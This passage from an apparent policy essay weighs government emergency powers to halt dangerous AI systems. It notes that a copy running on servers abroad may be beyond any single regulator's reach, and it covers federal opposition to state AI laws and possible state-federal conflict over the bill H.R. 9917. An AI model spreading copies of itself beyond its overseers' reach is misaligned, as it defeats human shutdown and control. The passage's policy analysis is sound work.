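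Geography also limits this power. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, which gives its regulators unusual reach. But a copy of an AI system on a server abroad may be outside the control of both state and federal authorities. Gruetzemacher argues that no single country could manage a widely distributed incident without getting foreign cooperation or violating another country's sovereignty.

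This objection defeats the claim that a kill switch could stop any dangerous AI system. The power could still be useful, since an early order could prevent a contained system from becoming a distributed one. Governments should therefore also invest in defences that work when the switch fails, such as power stations that people can shut down by hand.

### Federal opposition

President Trump has resisted new controls on AI. In December 2025 he signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, arguing that too many state rules hold back the industry, The Signal reported. In September 2026 he called proposals to slow AI development a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters. If California passes a shutdown law, the federal government may well try to block it in court. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade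 a judge, or Congress would have to override the law.

The same opposition affects H.R. 9917. Even if the bill passed, a Secretary who shared the president's view might never use the power. A state with its own power could then act instead, much as American states did early in the pandemic. But state and federal orders could conflict. California might order a developer to halt a model while a federal agency insisted that it keep running for national defence, and H.R. 9917 doesn't specify whose decision would prevail. The two governments could agree beforehand that a halt by either one takes effect at once, and that a named court will settle any conflict within three days.
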